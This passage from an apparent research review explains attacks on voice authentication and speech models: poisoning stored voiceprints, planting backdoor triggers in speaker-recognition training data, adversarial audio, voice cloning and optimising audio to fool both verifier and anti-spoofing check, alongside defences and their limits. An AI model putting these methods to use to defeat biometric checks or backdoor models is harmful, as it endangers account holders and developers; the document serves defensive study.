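| With the average, recent samples weighted more | 6–12% | 55–86% | 95–100% |
| With the closest stored sample | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |

The closest-sample rule was by far the easiest to exploit, because one stored sample near the attacker's voice is enough for the system to accept him. Giving more weight to recent samples also helped the attacker, as it can help a thief against a fraud model.

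Whether the reference accepts both people depends on whether the system keeps the old samples. Lovisotto and colleagues kept them all, and the system rejected the owner hardly more often than before. In earlier work on faces by Biggio and colleagues, the system discarded old samples as new ones arrived, so the attacker replaced the owner. Lovisotto and colleagues report that this system rejected more than 40% of the owner's attempts after five added samples and more than 90% after ten.

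Attackers with less knowledge did much worse. When they prepared their samples on a surrogate model, only about 15% of attacks succeeded within ten added samples, mostly because the target system rejected the samples. Even this test favoured the attacker, who could practise on the target system with other people's accounts. The simulation also added the glasses to photographs digitally, so it left out some of the difficulties of standing in front of a real camera.

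A service can look for the pattern that gradual drift leaves. Biggio and colleagues proposed undoing a series of updates if they quickly move the average outside a set region. Lovisotto and colleagues point out that this rule may block legitimate updates, since a new beard can also move a face consistently in one direction. Their method measures whether successive samples move the average in the same direction. It detected more than 99% of attacks after two added samples, with equal error rates between 7% and 14%. Glasses caused the most confusion, and a new microphone might cause similar confusion in voice recognition.

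How far these results apply to speaker verification is uncertain. Lovisotto and colleagues describe Apple's Siri, as of 2019, as adding good-quality samples to its stored reference, so some voice systems also update themselves. But they tested no voice system, and an attacker would need intermediate sounds that still work after passing through a microphone or phone line and also pass any anti-spoofing check. Drift is plausible because the averaging works the same way for voices, but the success rates for faces are weak evidence of how often the attack would work on a call.

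If the service accepts the attacker's first crafted sample, he is already in the account, and a thief who wants to make one transfer has little reason to continue. Drift in the voiceprint is more useful to someone who wants to come back repeatedly with his own voice.

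## How does poisoned training audio plant hidden behaviour in a model?

Unlike tampering with a single customer's voiceprint, tampering with training audio affects the network that processes everybody's speech. An attacker can use it to plant a backdoor, for example by teaching the network that any recording with a certain click comes from speaker A.

### Choosing data for someone else's training

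The attacker doesn't train the model himself. He supplies some recordings, and the developer later trains on them. Researchers treat this as a two-level optimisation, in which the attacker's problem contains the developer's:

Attacker: choose P to minimise A(θ*(P))

Developer: θ*(P) = the θ that minimises Σ L(F_θ(x), y) over all (x, y) in D ∪ P

In the developer's line, x is a recording, y is its label, θ is the set of parameters adjusted in training, and F_θ(x) is the model's answer for x. The loss L is a penalty that grows as the answer moves away from the label. D is the clean data, P is the poisoned data, and D ∪ P is the combined set the developer trains on. The developer searches for the parameters with the smallest total penalty, θ*(P), which depend on P because poisoned recordings count in the sum like any others.

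In the attacker's line, A measures how far the trained model is from doing what he wants. For a backdoor, A can be the total of L(F_θ*(T(x)), t), where T adds the trigger to a recording x and t is the answer the attacker wants. He can supply only a small share of the training set.

Solving this exactly would mean training a new model for every possible P. Most backdoor studies avoid the search by choosing a trigger by hand, adding it to some recordings and giving those recordings the target label. This works because of how training treats rare signals.

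### Why a rare signal becomes a rule

Suppose a developer has 10,000 recordings of 100 speakers. An attacker has added a click to 100 recordings of various people and labelled them all as speaker A, so the poisoning rate is 1%. A common loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the label. If the model uses only the voice, it might give speaker A a probability of 1% on each poisoned recording, for a loss of 4.6 each and 460 in total. If it gives the right speaker 98% on each of the 9,900 clean recordings, those losses total only 200. The poisoned 1% of the data then accounts for about 70% of the total loss, so training can greatly reduce the loss by fitting the poisoned recordings.

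The model can do that most easily by treating the click as a sign of speaker A. The click is in all 100 poisoned recordings and none of the clean ones, so this rule causes no errors on those.

Fortier, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition*, show how much it matters that each sound is consistently paired with one speaker. They trained speaker identification models on VoxCeleb2 after adding short clicks, from objects such as pens and keyboards, to some of the recordings. When they paired each of 20 clicks with a different speaker, the model chose the intended speaker 75.4% of the time on average. When they paired a single click with all 20 speakers, the model chose the intended one only 5.1% of the time, about what chance would give, and one of the other 19 in 94.7% of cases. It had learned to link the click to those 20 people, but the click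 gave it no way to tell which one was intended.

A test on clean audio doesn't reveal such a rule because none of the test recordings contain the click. Accuracy in the same study was 92.2% without poisoning, 92.1% with one backdoor and 91.1% with fifty. Developers could notice the one-point drop by comparing the model with one trained on clean data, but they usually have only the poisoned set. Even that comparison might mislead them, because small differences may be ordinary variation between training runs. In *GDBACK*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) found that some backdoored models scored higher than clean ones, in one case 78.3% against 76.7%.

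### Kinds of trigger

Researchers first planted backdoors in image classifiers. According to Xin and colleagues, early audio backdoors were based on the same idea and often used random noise as the trigger. Later designs use signals that listeners are less likely to notice.

The simplest trigger is an added sound. Xin and colleagues mixed rain, a whistle or a bird call into recordings for keyword classification, in which a model picks one word from a list of ten. For comparison, they tried a 21 kHz tone, which people can't hear, but it worked on at most 15% of clips. They attribute this to the sampling rate, since audio sampled 16,000 times a second can't represent frequencies above 8 kHz. In *SpeechGuard*, a defence study first presented at a 2024 conference, Xin and Lv (2026) planted similar backdoors with only 247 poisoned clips.

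If the trigger is an everyday sound such as rain, the attacker may not need to play it, because the weather can activate the backdoor. But he can't control when that happens, and the developer might notice that the system fails whenever it rains. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that common sounds are easier to detect.

An attacker can also change the prosody of the speech, meaning its pitch, speed, loudness or emotional tone. Xiong and colleagues tested several such triggers on speaker identification. Slowed speech succeeded in 93% to 100% of attempts, depending on the model and data, and raised pitch combined with a short masked sound succeeded in nearly all. Mohammadi and colleagues describe the pitch trigger as imperceptible. This seems doubtful for Xiong and colleagues' version, because an automatic predictor of speech quality scored it at 1.29, compared with 4.08 for clean speech.

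Voice conversion keeps the words but makes them sound as if someone else had said them. An attacker can use the sound of the converted voice as the trigger, so there is no fixed noise for a reviewer to search for. Xiong and colleagues cite one such attack from 2023 and another from 2024 based on emotional tone, but include neither in their comparison.

The least noticeable triggers change the timing within a sound. Speech is a sum of waves of different frequencies, each with a strength and a phase, which is its position in its cycle. A spectrogram, the usual picture of speech, shows the strengths but not the phases. Earlier attacks replaced some of the phases with a fixed pattern. Xiong and colleagues instead use an all-pass filter, which ideally leaves every frequency at its original strength but delays some more than others. If φₓ(ω) is the original phase at frequency ω and φ_H(ω) is the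 filter's contribution, the new phase and the added delay are:

φ_y(ω) = φₓ(ω) + φ_H(ω)

τ(ω) = −dφ_H(ω)/dω

Every poisoned recording gets the same added delay, known as group delay, but its phases still depend on what the person said. To find out what the model had learned, the researchers tested the altered phase and the altered strengths separately. With only the altered phase, the model assigned 99.8% of recordings to the target speaker. With only the altered strengths, it assigned 0.3%, about the same as for clean speech. The trigger also had to be precise. Moving the filter's centre frequency by an eighth cut the success rate from 98.7% to 1.5% or less.

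A trigger that works in a digital file may not work through a loudspeaker. Fortier and colleagues added their clicks only digitally, but Xiong and colleagues used a phone to play 200 altered recordings for each of three models and re-recorded them one metre away in an ordinary room. Two models still attributed the recordings to the target speaker at least 96% of the time, but the third did so only 78% of the time, down from 96% for the digital files.

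### How much poison the attacks needed

In all of the attacks in this table, the attacker also changed the labels of the poisoned recordings.

| Study | Task | Trigger | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xin and colleagues | Keyword classification, 10 words | Rain, whistle or bird call | 5% | 96–100% | 93% → 91–93% |
| Xin and Lv | Keyword classification, 10 words | Noise, whistle or high tone | 1% | 99.5–100% | 93% → 91–95% |
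| Fortier and colleagues, one target | Speaker identification, 5,994 speakers | Click | 0.85% | 97.5% | 92.2% → 92.1% |
| Fortier and colleagues, 50 targets | Speaker identification, 5,994 speakers | 50 different clicks | 16.6% | 50–93%, mean 66% | 92.2% → 91.1% |
| Xiong and colleagues, LibriSpeech | Speaker identification, 251 speakers | Group delay | 5% | 95–100% | 98–100% → 99–100% |
| Xiong and colleagues, VoxCeleb1 | Speaker identification, 251 speakers | Group delay | 5% | 95–98% | 75–80% → 74–81% |

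The two attacks used similar numbers of poisoned recordings, although the percentages differ. Fortier and colleagues altered 1,062 segments to plant a single backdoor, and Xin and colleagues poisoned about 1,000 clips, which made up 5% of a much smaller collection. If the number of poisoned recordings matters more than their share, enlarging a training set may protect it less than one would expect, but the tasks differ too much to settle this.

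Planting many backdoors at once is harder. With 50 targets, the weakest click worked about half the time and the strongest 93% of the time. Fortier and colleagues suspect that the model treats the less distinctive clicks as noise, but did not test this.

### Speakers who were not in the training data

All the speaker identification results above are for a closed set of people whose recordings the developer used in training. A bank that uses speaker verification has customers whose recordings were not in the training data, and the attack works much less well against them.

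Training on a trigger can make the network give any caller whose audio contains it an embedding like that of training speaker A. This helps the attacker get into a customer's account only if the customer's voiceprint is close to A's embedding. Fortier and colleagues tested this on a model with 20 backdoors, pairing each target speaker with the most similar of 1,211 enrolled speakers. The pairs' cosine similarities ranged from 0.33 to 0.73, and most attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time.

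They then gave the attacker a better chance by finding the 20 closest pairs first and training a new model with those targets. The similarities now ranged from 0.75 to 0.98, and several attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, but some still failed. Few customers would be exposed to this version, because the closest training speaker for most enrolled people had a similarity of only 0.50 to 0.70. The attacker would also need recordings of the victim before the developer trained the model, to find a similar voice in the training data.

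*Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification* proposed a way around this in 2020. The attacker divides the training speakers into groups and gives each group its own trigger, hoping that one of the triggers will match any given victim closely enough to pass verification. Fortier and colleagues object that the attacker might have to try as many as 25 triggers, each in a separate login attempt, and they could not get the method to work on VoxCeleb2.

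The backdoors raised the equal error rate for verifying ordinary speech only slightly, from 2.38% to at most 2.61% on the main test, so a developer would probably not notice them. But a well-hidden backdoor can still be of little use against a particular customer.

### Poisoning with correct labels

Wrong labels can expose an attack, because a reviewer who hears "stop" in a clip labelled "yes" can spot the error. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker avoids this by adding the trigger only to recordings that already have the target label. He might add the sound of rain to clips of people saying "yes", in the hope that the model will later classify any recording with that sound as "yes".

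Poisoning with correct labels usually takes more recordings than poisoning with changed labels, because the model can already predict the label from the spoken word and gains less from learning the trigger. Xin and colleagues needed a poisoning rate of 5% to exceed 90% success on a convolutional network with correct labels, compared with 2% when they changed the labels. A recurrent network, which processes the audio in sequence, needed a higher rate. Xiong and colleagues leave clean-label versions of their delay trigger to future research.

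### Changing the transcript of an unaltered recording

Speech-to-text is a harder target than keyword classification because the attacker has to change part of a sequence of words. VenoMave, an attack by Aghakhani and colleagues, does this without a trigger. The attacker chooses one recording in advance, for example of someone saying "three eight two", and poisons the training data so that the model later transcribes the unaltered recording as "three nine two".

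The attack targeted a hybrid system, which has two parts. A neural network cuts the audio into short overlapping frames and estimates which speech sound each one contains. A decoder then finds the most probable sequence of words. To change "eight" into "nine", the attacker has to make the network misclassify a series of frames as the sounds of "nine", in an order that the decoder will accept.

For each of these frames, the researchers alter training frames that really do come from the word "nine". They change them until the network's internal description of the target frame lies in the middle of the poisoned ones, by making this quantity small:

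‖Φ(x_t) − (1/n) Σ Φ(xᵢ)‖² / ‖Φ(x_t)‖²

Here x_t is the target frame, the xᵢ are the n poisoned frames, and Φ gives the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final layer. That layer separates sounds with straight boundaries, so if it places the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) in the same class, it must also place (1, 1) there, which lies halfway between them. Once the network has learned to classify the poisoned frames as "nine", it should therefore classify the target frame as "nine" too.

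But the network's internal descriptions change whenever the developer trains it on different data. The researchers therefore train surrogate models from scratch, adjust the poisoned recordings, and repeat both steps, which gives an approximate solution to the two-level problem. In an earlier version of the paper, the attack worked 43% of the time with one surrogate and 77% to 87% of the time with several, presumably because the poison depended less on the quirks of any one model.

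Their main test used TIDIGITS, a collection of spoken digits recorded in quiet conditions. In the published version, the attack succeeded more than 83% of the time after the researchers altered an average of 25.44 seconds of audio, or 0.17% of the training set. On Speech Commands, a larger collection of single words, it succeeded 73.3% of the time with 0.14% of the training set poisoned.

These rates measure duration, so they aren't comparable with those in the table. According to the earlier version, the 25 seconds were spread over about 388 recordings, which is 4.5% of the 8,623 in the training set. An attacker would therefore need to get many files into the collection, even though he changes only a fraction of a second in each.

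The earlier version also shows that the attack depends on audible noise. When the researchers held the noise closer to the limit of human hearing, the success rate fell from 87% to 43%, and with a stricter limit it fell to zero. The clips that worked best therefore probably sounded noisy. Accuracy on clean audio fell from 98.8% to 97.8%, nearly doubling the error rate.

Success remained above 80% when the attacker did not know the developer's network design or training settings, as long as the developer also used a hybrid system. Only 36.4% of the attacks carried over when the researchers used the same poisoned data to train an end-to-end system, which uses one network to turn audio directly into text. VenoMave is therefore good evidence that poisoned training data can corrupt a chosen transcript in a small digit recogniser, but much weaker evidence about large speech-to-text systems. The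 attack is also of limited use against a live caller, because the attacker prepares the poison for one recording and a person never says the same words in exactly the same way twice.

### Finding and removing backdoors

A developer can look for triggers in incoming audio, check the training data, or try to repair the model. The published tests cover different triggers and tasks, so their results don't rank the defences.

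SpeechGuard checks incoming audio. It mixes each clip with many others and looks at whether the model's answer changes. A clean recording of "yes" becomes confusing when it is mixed with other words, but a strong trigger keeps producing the target word. Xin and Lv measure this with entropy, averaged over N mixtures:

H = (1/N) Σₙ (−Σᵢ pₙᵢ log₂ pₙᵢ)

where pₙᵢ is the probability that the model gives to word i in mixture n. With ten words, complete uncertainty gives 3.32 bits, whereas a probability of 99% for one word gives only about 0.11. SpeechGuard flags a clip if H is below a threshold, which the developer sets using clean recordings.

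At a false alarm rate of 1%, the detector missed at most 1.5% of triggered clips on a convolutional network and between 2.9% and 16.1% on a recurrent network. Allowing 5% false alarms reduced the recurrent network's miss rate to between 2.6% and 10.0%. Triggered clips are probably rare, so most alerts would still be false.

SpeechGuard therefore tries to clean the flagged clips instead of rejecting them. A second network hides the parts of the spectrogram that seem to belong to the trigger. This cut the attack success rate from at least 98% to between 0.4% and 9.4%, and the model then recognised 61% to 95% of the cleaned clips correctly. The same process lowered accuracy on clean recordings by 14 to 36 percentage points with the cleaner built for random noise, and by 1 to 11 points with those built for other triggers. Training the cleaner also requires pairs of triggered and clean recordings,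 so someone may have to work out what the flagged clips contain.

Before training, Mohammadi and colleagues' 2025 defence checks each account's recordings for the raised pitch and high-frequency energy of one known trigger. A classifier then checks the accounts for both the trigger and replaced recordings. In two test runs, the first stage caught every triggered account, but it wrongly flagged 28 of 939 other accounts in one run and 30 of 2,108 in the other. It also set aside 59 accounts for manual review in the first run and 112 in the second. After the classifier stage, 19% to 29% of the accounts labelled "triggered" were mislabelled, depending on the data set.

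The paper reports that the defence reduces attack success from 95–100% to 4–15%. The 95–100% figure comes from other researchers' earlier work on much shorter recordings, so this is not a before-and-after comparison. The 4–15% figure also seems to count triggered accounts that the classifier missed, rather than callers who fooled a verifier.

General-purpose defences did poorly against the delay trigger. Xiong and colleagues tested several on speaker identification:

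| Defence | Effect on the backdoor | Effect on clean speech |
|---|---|---|
| Downsampling to 8 kHz | Success still 78–97% | Accuracy fell to 10–56% |
| Removing frequencies above 3.4 kHz | Success still 97–99% | Accuracy fell to 13–14% on two models and 94% on the third |
| Small random changes to phase | Almost none | Almost none |
| Pruning neurons that are rarely active on clean speech | Weaker only after heavy pruning | Noticeable loss of accuracy after heavy pruning |
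| Further training on clean recordings | Almost none | None, or a small improvement |

The high success rates after downsampling and filtering are hard to interpret on the two models that could no longer recognise ordinary speech, because such a model may assign many recordings to the target speaker whether or not they contain the trigger. The result on the third model is more convincing, because that model still recognised 94% of filtered clean recordings correctly and the backdoor worked 98% of the time.

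Xiong and colleagues also tried Neural Cleanse, a method that reconstructs a possible trigger for each speaker and looks for one that stands out. It gave the real target an anomaly score of 1.71, below the usual cut-off of 2, and some speakers who were not targets scored as high or higher.

None of these studies tested an attacker who had adapted his trigger to the defence. Even an attacker who hadn't could probably avoid some of the defences by using a different kind of trigger. A delay filter, for example, adds no pitch or high-frequency energy for Mohammadi and colleagues' first stage to detect. SpeechGuard's cleaner might also leave this trigger in place, because the cleaner keeps the original phase when it rebuilds the sound. The reported detection rates apply only to the triggers tested, and would probably be lower against an attacker who knows how the defences work.

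## How does manipulated audio fool a model that was trained on clean data?

An attacker who can't reach the training data or the stored voiceprints can still choose what audio to submit, and even a cleanly trained network can badly misjudge some of it. If he has information about the model, he can compute an adversarial example, adjusting a recording until the model gives the answer he wants. He can also ignore the model and imitate the customer by replaying, converting or synthesising her voice, which requires recordings of her. *The Attacker's Perspective on Automatic Speaker Verification* (2020) makes the same distinction and calls the imitations "non-proactive" attacks.

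### Small changes that add up

Kamel and colleagues write the adversarial attack as a constrained optimisation. The attacker looks for the smallest change δ to a recording x that produces the answer t:

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ, subject to f(x + δ) = t and every sample of x + δ lying between −1 and 1

Here f(x) is the model's answer for x, and ‖δ‖ₚ measures the size of the change. The last condition keeps the result a valid audio file. In practice, attackers often fix a limit ε on how far any sample may move, then push the score as far as they can within that limit. If s(x) is the similarity between a recording and the victim's voiceprint, one step is:

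x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ s(x))

The gradient ∇ₓ s(x) gives, for each audio sample, the rate at which the similarity rises as that sample's value increases. The sign function keeps only the sign of each rate, so every sample moves by ε in the direction that raises the similarity.

Suppose a three-second recording has 48,000 samples and a similarity of 0.30 with the voiceprint, and the slopes, which measure how much the similarity changes as each sample changes, have an average size of 0.01. Moving one average sample by 0.001 raises the similarity by 0.00001. Moving every sample by 0.001 in the direction that raises the similarity adds 0.48, for a total of 0.78, which would pass a threshold of 0.75. Random noise of the same strength would barely affect the score, because about half of the changes would lower it. The slopes also change as the recording changes, so the stronger methods take many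 small steps, recompute the gradient each time and pull back any sample that has moved too far.

In tests on digital files, manipulated audio can greatly increase a model's errors. According to Kamel and colleagues, Kreuk and colleagues (2018) used a single-step method to raise a neural verifier's false positive rate from 4.9% to 94.6%. Joshi and colleagues (2021) reduced the accuracy of systems based on x-vectors, an early type of neural speaker embedding, to nearly zero without changing the value of any audio sample by more than 0.001.

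### Attacking without the gradient

Computing the gradient requires the model's parameters, which a bank has no reason to publish. An attacker can estimate it instead by submitting many slightly different versions of a recording and noting which ones raise the similarity score. The FakeBob attack by Chen and colleagues (2021) works this way, but it needs thousands of queries for each recording, and that many failed logins could attract attention. It also needs the similarity score, which production systems probably don't return.

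An attacker can avoid the queries by computing the gradient on his own surrogate model and hoping that the target's slopes are similar. They don't have to match exactly. In the example above, suppose all the slopes are the same size and the surrogate gives the right direction for 80% of the samples. The changes to the other 20% cancel part of the gain, leaving 60% of it, so the similarity rises by 0.29 instead of 0.48. If the surrogate is right for only 60% of the samples, the similarity rises by just 0.10. Optimising against several surrogates at once favours changes that help on all of them, which are more likely to help on the target too. QFA2SR (2023), another attack by Chen and colleagues, combines surrogates this way and never queries the target while preparing the audio.

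Audio that fools one model can still work poorly on a different one. *Dictionary Attacks on Speaker Verification* (2022) tested audio designed to match many enrolled people at once. Audio optimised against an x-vector network succeeded 73.3% of the time on that network, but only 5% to 9% on three others.

Kamel and colleagues report these success rates for attacks on speaker recognition:

| Attacker's access | Target | Attack success rate |
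|---|---|---|
| Full access, audio supplied as a file | x-vector system | 98% |
| Full access, audio played through the air | The same x-vector system | 50% |
| Scores from thousands of queries per recording | i-vector system, an older statistical design | 90.5% |
| Surrogates only, no queries | Commercial services | Up to 89.3% |
| No model parameters, audio played during live speech | Real-time system | 85% |

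The targets in the table differ, so the results don't show a steady decline as conditions become more realistic. Only the two x-vector results, from a 2020 study by Li and colleagues (a different group from the one that studied enrolment), compare the same attack on the same system, which isolates the effect of playing the audio aloud.

### What a loudspeaker and a room change

*Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (2019) distinguishes audio passed to the model as a file from audio played towards a microphone. A simple model of the second case is:

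y = h ∗ (x + δ) + n

The microphone records y = h ∗ x + n, where x is the played audio, h is the room's impulse response, and n is background noise. The impulse response describes the delayed and weakened copies of the sound that the room produces, and convolution (∗) adds them up. Each recorded sample is therefore a blend of many played ones, so a change that the attacker placed precisely may now push the score the wrong way. The voice stays recognizable because its patterns last far longer than a single sample.

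An attacker can allow for distortion during playback by optimising the average score over many simulated rooms and noise levels. In *Dictionary Attacks on Speaker Verification*, simulated playback made ordinary adversarial audio nearly ineffective, but audio optimised under random playback conditions succeeded about as often with playback as without it. Real rooms are less predictable than simulated ones, and about half of Li and colleagues' successful attacks failed in them even though the optimisation included an estimated room response.

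Other physical tests went much better for the attacker. In *Attack on practical speaker verification system using universal adversarial perturbations* (2021), the attacker spoke normally while a laptop beside him played the adversarial noise. The attack succeeded in every test where attacker and victim were the same gender, compared with about 80% for earlier methods. Kamel and colleagues also report that an attack by Xiao and colleagues (2025), which changes a voice's timbre, succeeded 95.1% of the time in digital tests. Their text describes the attack as robust after playback, but their table gives 50%. Playback is therefore a serious obstacle, though its effect varies with the attack and the room.

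Playing audio through a loudspeaker can also reveal the attack. When the 2021 researchers tested a replay detector, 67.7% of their examples passed, compared with 37.7% of examples from earlier studies, which were played entirely through a loudspeaker. *AdvSV* (2023), a collection of adversarial recordings replayed through various phones and speakers, found that detecting playback was easier than detecting the adversarial change. Its detector had an overall equal error rate of 6.66%.

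If an attacker feeds audio straight into a phone line, the sound doesn't pass through a loudspeaker or a room. However, the telephone network narrows its frequency range and compresses it, which may also remove a small perturbation. The 50% result is therefore not an estimate for telephone banking.

### Attacks on speech-to-text

In the best-known early attack on speech-to-text, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used full knowledge of a model to alter recordings slightly so that the model transcribed a phrase of their choice. Their method is the same constrained optimisation, except that the score measures the probability the model assigns to the whole target sentence. Such attacks were difficult to carry out through the air. *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks* describes one attack from the period that worked only through the loudspeaker used to prepare it, and another that required knowledge of the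 victim's hardware.

*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) tests a newer approach that works with features of the speech and a vocoder, a component that turns such features back into sound. The researchers played 100 English utterances from three people through a loudspeaker and re-recorded them on a phone. They measured the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words the person actually said. Unaltered recordings had a rate of 7.45% after playback, and adversarial ones 78.23%, so the playback alone explains little of the damage. The phone faced the loudspeaker, and the volume never changed. The researchers call the test an initial validation and leave other rooms, distances and devices to later work.

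The result shows that an attacker can make a transcript useless over the air, which would be enough to disrupt a phone menu. But a high word error rate is not evidence that the attacker can choose the replacement words, as Carlini and Wagner did.

### Why a cloned voice can land near the voiceprint

The simplest imitation is a recording of the customer. Its embedding is close to her voiceprint, but it contains only what she said at the time, so asking the caller to repeat a random phrase can stop the attack. With voice cloning, an attacker can generate phrases she never recorded.

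*De-AntiFake* (2025) describes the two usual methods of cloning a voice. In text-to-speech cloning, a model takes written text and an embedding of the target speaker and produces acoustic features, which a vocoder turns into sound. Voice conversion uses that embedding to change the timbre of someone else's speech. Developers train both kinds of model to reproduce what makes one speaker sound different from another. A speaker verifier measures much the same characteristics and largely ignores the words, so the cloning model doesn't need access to the bank's verifier to fool it. "Zero-shot" systems can clone people who were not in their training data.

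Human mimicry is much less effective. Kamel and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Hautamäki and colleagues in which professional impersonators raised the false acceptance rate only from 9.03% to 11.61%. Impersonators may focus on mannerisms that listeners notice but that a verifier doesn't necessarily measure.

Cloning already worked much better by 2015, when Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used a commercial voice-morphing tool and a few minutes of speech, and verifiers accepted 80% to 90% of the attempts. *When Fine-Tuning is Not Enough* (2025) describes voices cloned from varying amounts of reference speech, down to a single sentence. Every sample scored above 0.70 on a separate speaker verification model. This was a quality check for a data set rather than an attack on a system with a strict threshold, so it shows that one sentence can produce a close match but not how often a bank would accept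 it.

In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a much stricter threshold, which let in only 0.01% of ordinary impostors. They trained three publicly available cloning systems on 20 minutes of speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers. The verifier accepted 43.1% of the samples from a voice conversion system, and 56.2% and 82.7% from two text-to-speech systems. These clones were thousands of times more likely to pass than a stranger's normal voice.

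Raising the threshold would not help much, because the best clones are about as close to the voiceprint as real speech. The clones from the three systems had average similarities of 0.56, 0.60 and 0.68, while two genuine recordings of one person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8. A threshold of 0.68 would still accept roughly half of the best system's clones and would reject many customers.

The paper refers to "commercial" verification systems, but the model it describes is a research network trained on VoxCeleb. The attacker had 20 minutes of clean speech and supplied the clones as files. The acceptance rates are good evidence about a strong verifier working alone, but a particular bank's system might do better or worse.

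### How an anti-spoofing check works

An anti-spoofing check looks for traces that synthesis or playback leaves in the sound. Older checks calculate features of the spectrum and pass them to a classifier. Later ones, such as RawNet2 and AASIST, take the raw waveform and learn which irregularities in time and frequency matter. Many recent checks add a large speech model already trained on huge amounts of ordinary speech. The one Hong and colleagues used in their tests was trained on 436,000 hours.

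The check gives each recording a score for how genuine it seems. In the simplest combination, the service accepts a caller only if both scores pass:

accept if s_v > τ_v and s_c > τ_c

where s_v and s_c are the scores from the verifier and the check, and τ_v and τ_c are their thresholds. Every clone must now pass two tests, but so must every customer. If each test wrongly rejects 3% of genuine calls and the errors are independent, the service turns away 5.9% of its customers instead of 3%.

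Kamel and colleagues describe an influential attack on this combination, in which Kassis and Hengartner (2023) used minor signal processing to get past both the verifier and the check. The attack was less effective against checks built on large pre-trained speech models, and it depended on the attacker being able to feed audio through a modified phone, which high-security apps often block. Large public tests since then show how much protection a check can add.

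ASVspoof is a series of challenges in which research teams build anti-spoofing systems and the organisers test them on hidden attacks. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes the fifth edition, which used recordings that almost 2,000 people made on their own equipment. One track simulated telephone calls, with the fake speech fed straight into the line. The organisers' verifier had an equal error rate of about 5% for ordinary impostors and much higher rates for cloned voices.

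They scored complete systems with a weighted cost:

cost = 1.58 · P_miss + 0.16 · P_stranger + 0.84 · P_spoof

P_miss is the share of genuine customers the system rejects, P_stranger is the share of ordinary impostors it accepts, and P_spoof is the share of fakes it accepts. A system that accepts everyone has a cost of 1. A system that rejects 2% of customers and accepts 1% of ordinary impostors and 5% of fakes has a cost of about 0.075.

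| System in the telephone track | Cost |
|---|---|
| Organisers' verifier without a check | 0.69 |
| Same verifier with the organisers' AASIST check | 0.68 |
| Best entry using only the permitted training data | 0.28 |
| Best entry using outside data and pre-trained models | 0.08 |

The organisers' check was nearly useless, even though similar designs had done well in earlier challenges. The best entry reduced the cost score by almost 90%. Knowing that a system has an anti-spoofing check is therefore of little use without knowing how well the check handles current fakes. The best entry also combined one verifier with twelve checks, and a bank would have to run all of them while the caller waited.

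The weights are based on 5% of calls being fake, which is probably far more than a bank receives. With fewer fakes, rejected customers would count for more, and a bank might choose a more lenient threshold than the one that scores best in the challenge.

### Synthesis methods missing from the training data

A fake-speech detector learns from examples of fake speech, but an attacker can use a method that the detector's developer has never heard of. Hong and colleagues measured the difference this makes, and the separate detection track of ASVspoof 5 provides a much larger comparison.

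| Check | Test speech | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues' best check | Same cloning systems as in training | 0.83% |
| Same check | English fakes from ASVspoof 2021 | 3.5–4.6% |
| Same check | Eight newer text-to-speech systems | 24.84% |
| Organisers' AASIST check | ASVspoof 5 | 29.1% |
| Best entry using only the permitted training data | ASVspoof 5 | 8.6% |
| Best entry using outside data and pre-trained models | ASVspoof 5 | 2.6% |

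Hong and colleagues conclude that checks largely memorise the traces of particular synthesis methods. A check with an error rate of 24.84% is no use on a phone line, because it would reject a quarter of genuine customers and miss a quarter of the fakes. But the newer systems contributed only 169 fake clips, so the true rate could easily be six points higher or lower. The drop in accuracy is real, but new synthesis methods may not explain all of it. The clips came mainly from closed or demonstration-only systems, and their recording quality may have differed from that of the training speech. Adding noise to the familiar test speech raised the error rate from 0.83% to 16.24%, so a difference in quality alone could matter a lot. The English fakes from 2021 were also unfamiliar, yet the error rate for them stayed below 5%.

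ASVspoof 5 shows that a check can do well on unfamiliar fakes. The organisers used different attacks for training, development and final testing, and the best entry had an error rate of only 2.6%. However, about half of the 16 final attacks were variants of systems in the development data, so they were not entirely unfamiliar. The attacks also date from 2024 or earlier, so they don't include the newest cloning systems. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) adds that the organisers did not fully disclose how they made the attacks, which makes the results harder to reproduce.

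Older fakes can be harder to detect than newer ones. In *ASVspoof 5*, a longer analysis of the same challenge, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) report that for teams without outside data, the hardest attack to detect was an old system that joins snippets of recorded speech, and the easiest were two modern zero-shot systems. The snippets are real speech, so they may lack the traces that neural synthesis leaves. For teams with pre-trained models, the old system was among the easiest to detect, and a publicly available zero-shot system was the hardest.

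Compression also makes detection harder. Detection was hardest with a neural codec, which compresses speech with one network and rebuilds it with another, probably leaving machine-made traces in genuine speech as well. Narrow-band codecs of the kind used in telephony were the next hardest. In Hong and colleagues' tests, training on noisy speech reduced the error rate in noise from 16.24% to 2.55%, and many of the leading ASVspoof teams trained on compressed speech.

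These error rates also assume that someone chose the threshold after seeing the results, which a bank can't do. The organisers therefore fixed one in advance at −0.64, on a scale where scores above zero favour genuine speech. The best entry in the detection track gave every recording a score between 0 and 1, so all of the fakes passed. Converting its scores y with log(y / (1 − y)) largely solved the problem. The organisers had encouraged but not required teams to calibrate their scores, so this isn't evidence that the detector was poor. But a bank that used the unconverted scores with this threshold would have had no protection.

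### Attacking the verifier and the check together

An attacker can also optimise audio against the check. *Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of automatic speaker verification* (2019) describes itself as the first study to try this. According to Kamel and colleagues, white-box tests by Liu and colleagues in the same year raised the error rate to between 85% and 95%. A rate above 50% is worse than guessing, because the check then scores most fakes as more genuine than most real speech.

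To get past both models, the attacker starts with a synthetic recording x and looks for a change δ that makes a combined loss small:

L(δ) = L_v(x + δ) + λ · L_c(x + δ)

L_v is large when the recording is far from the victim's voiceprint, and L_c is large when the check classifies it as fake. λ sets the balance between them. Reducing one can increase the other, since a change that hides signs of synthesis may also make the voice less like the victim's. Starting with a good clone helps because L_v is already small, so most of the change can go towards fooling the check.

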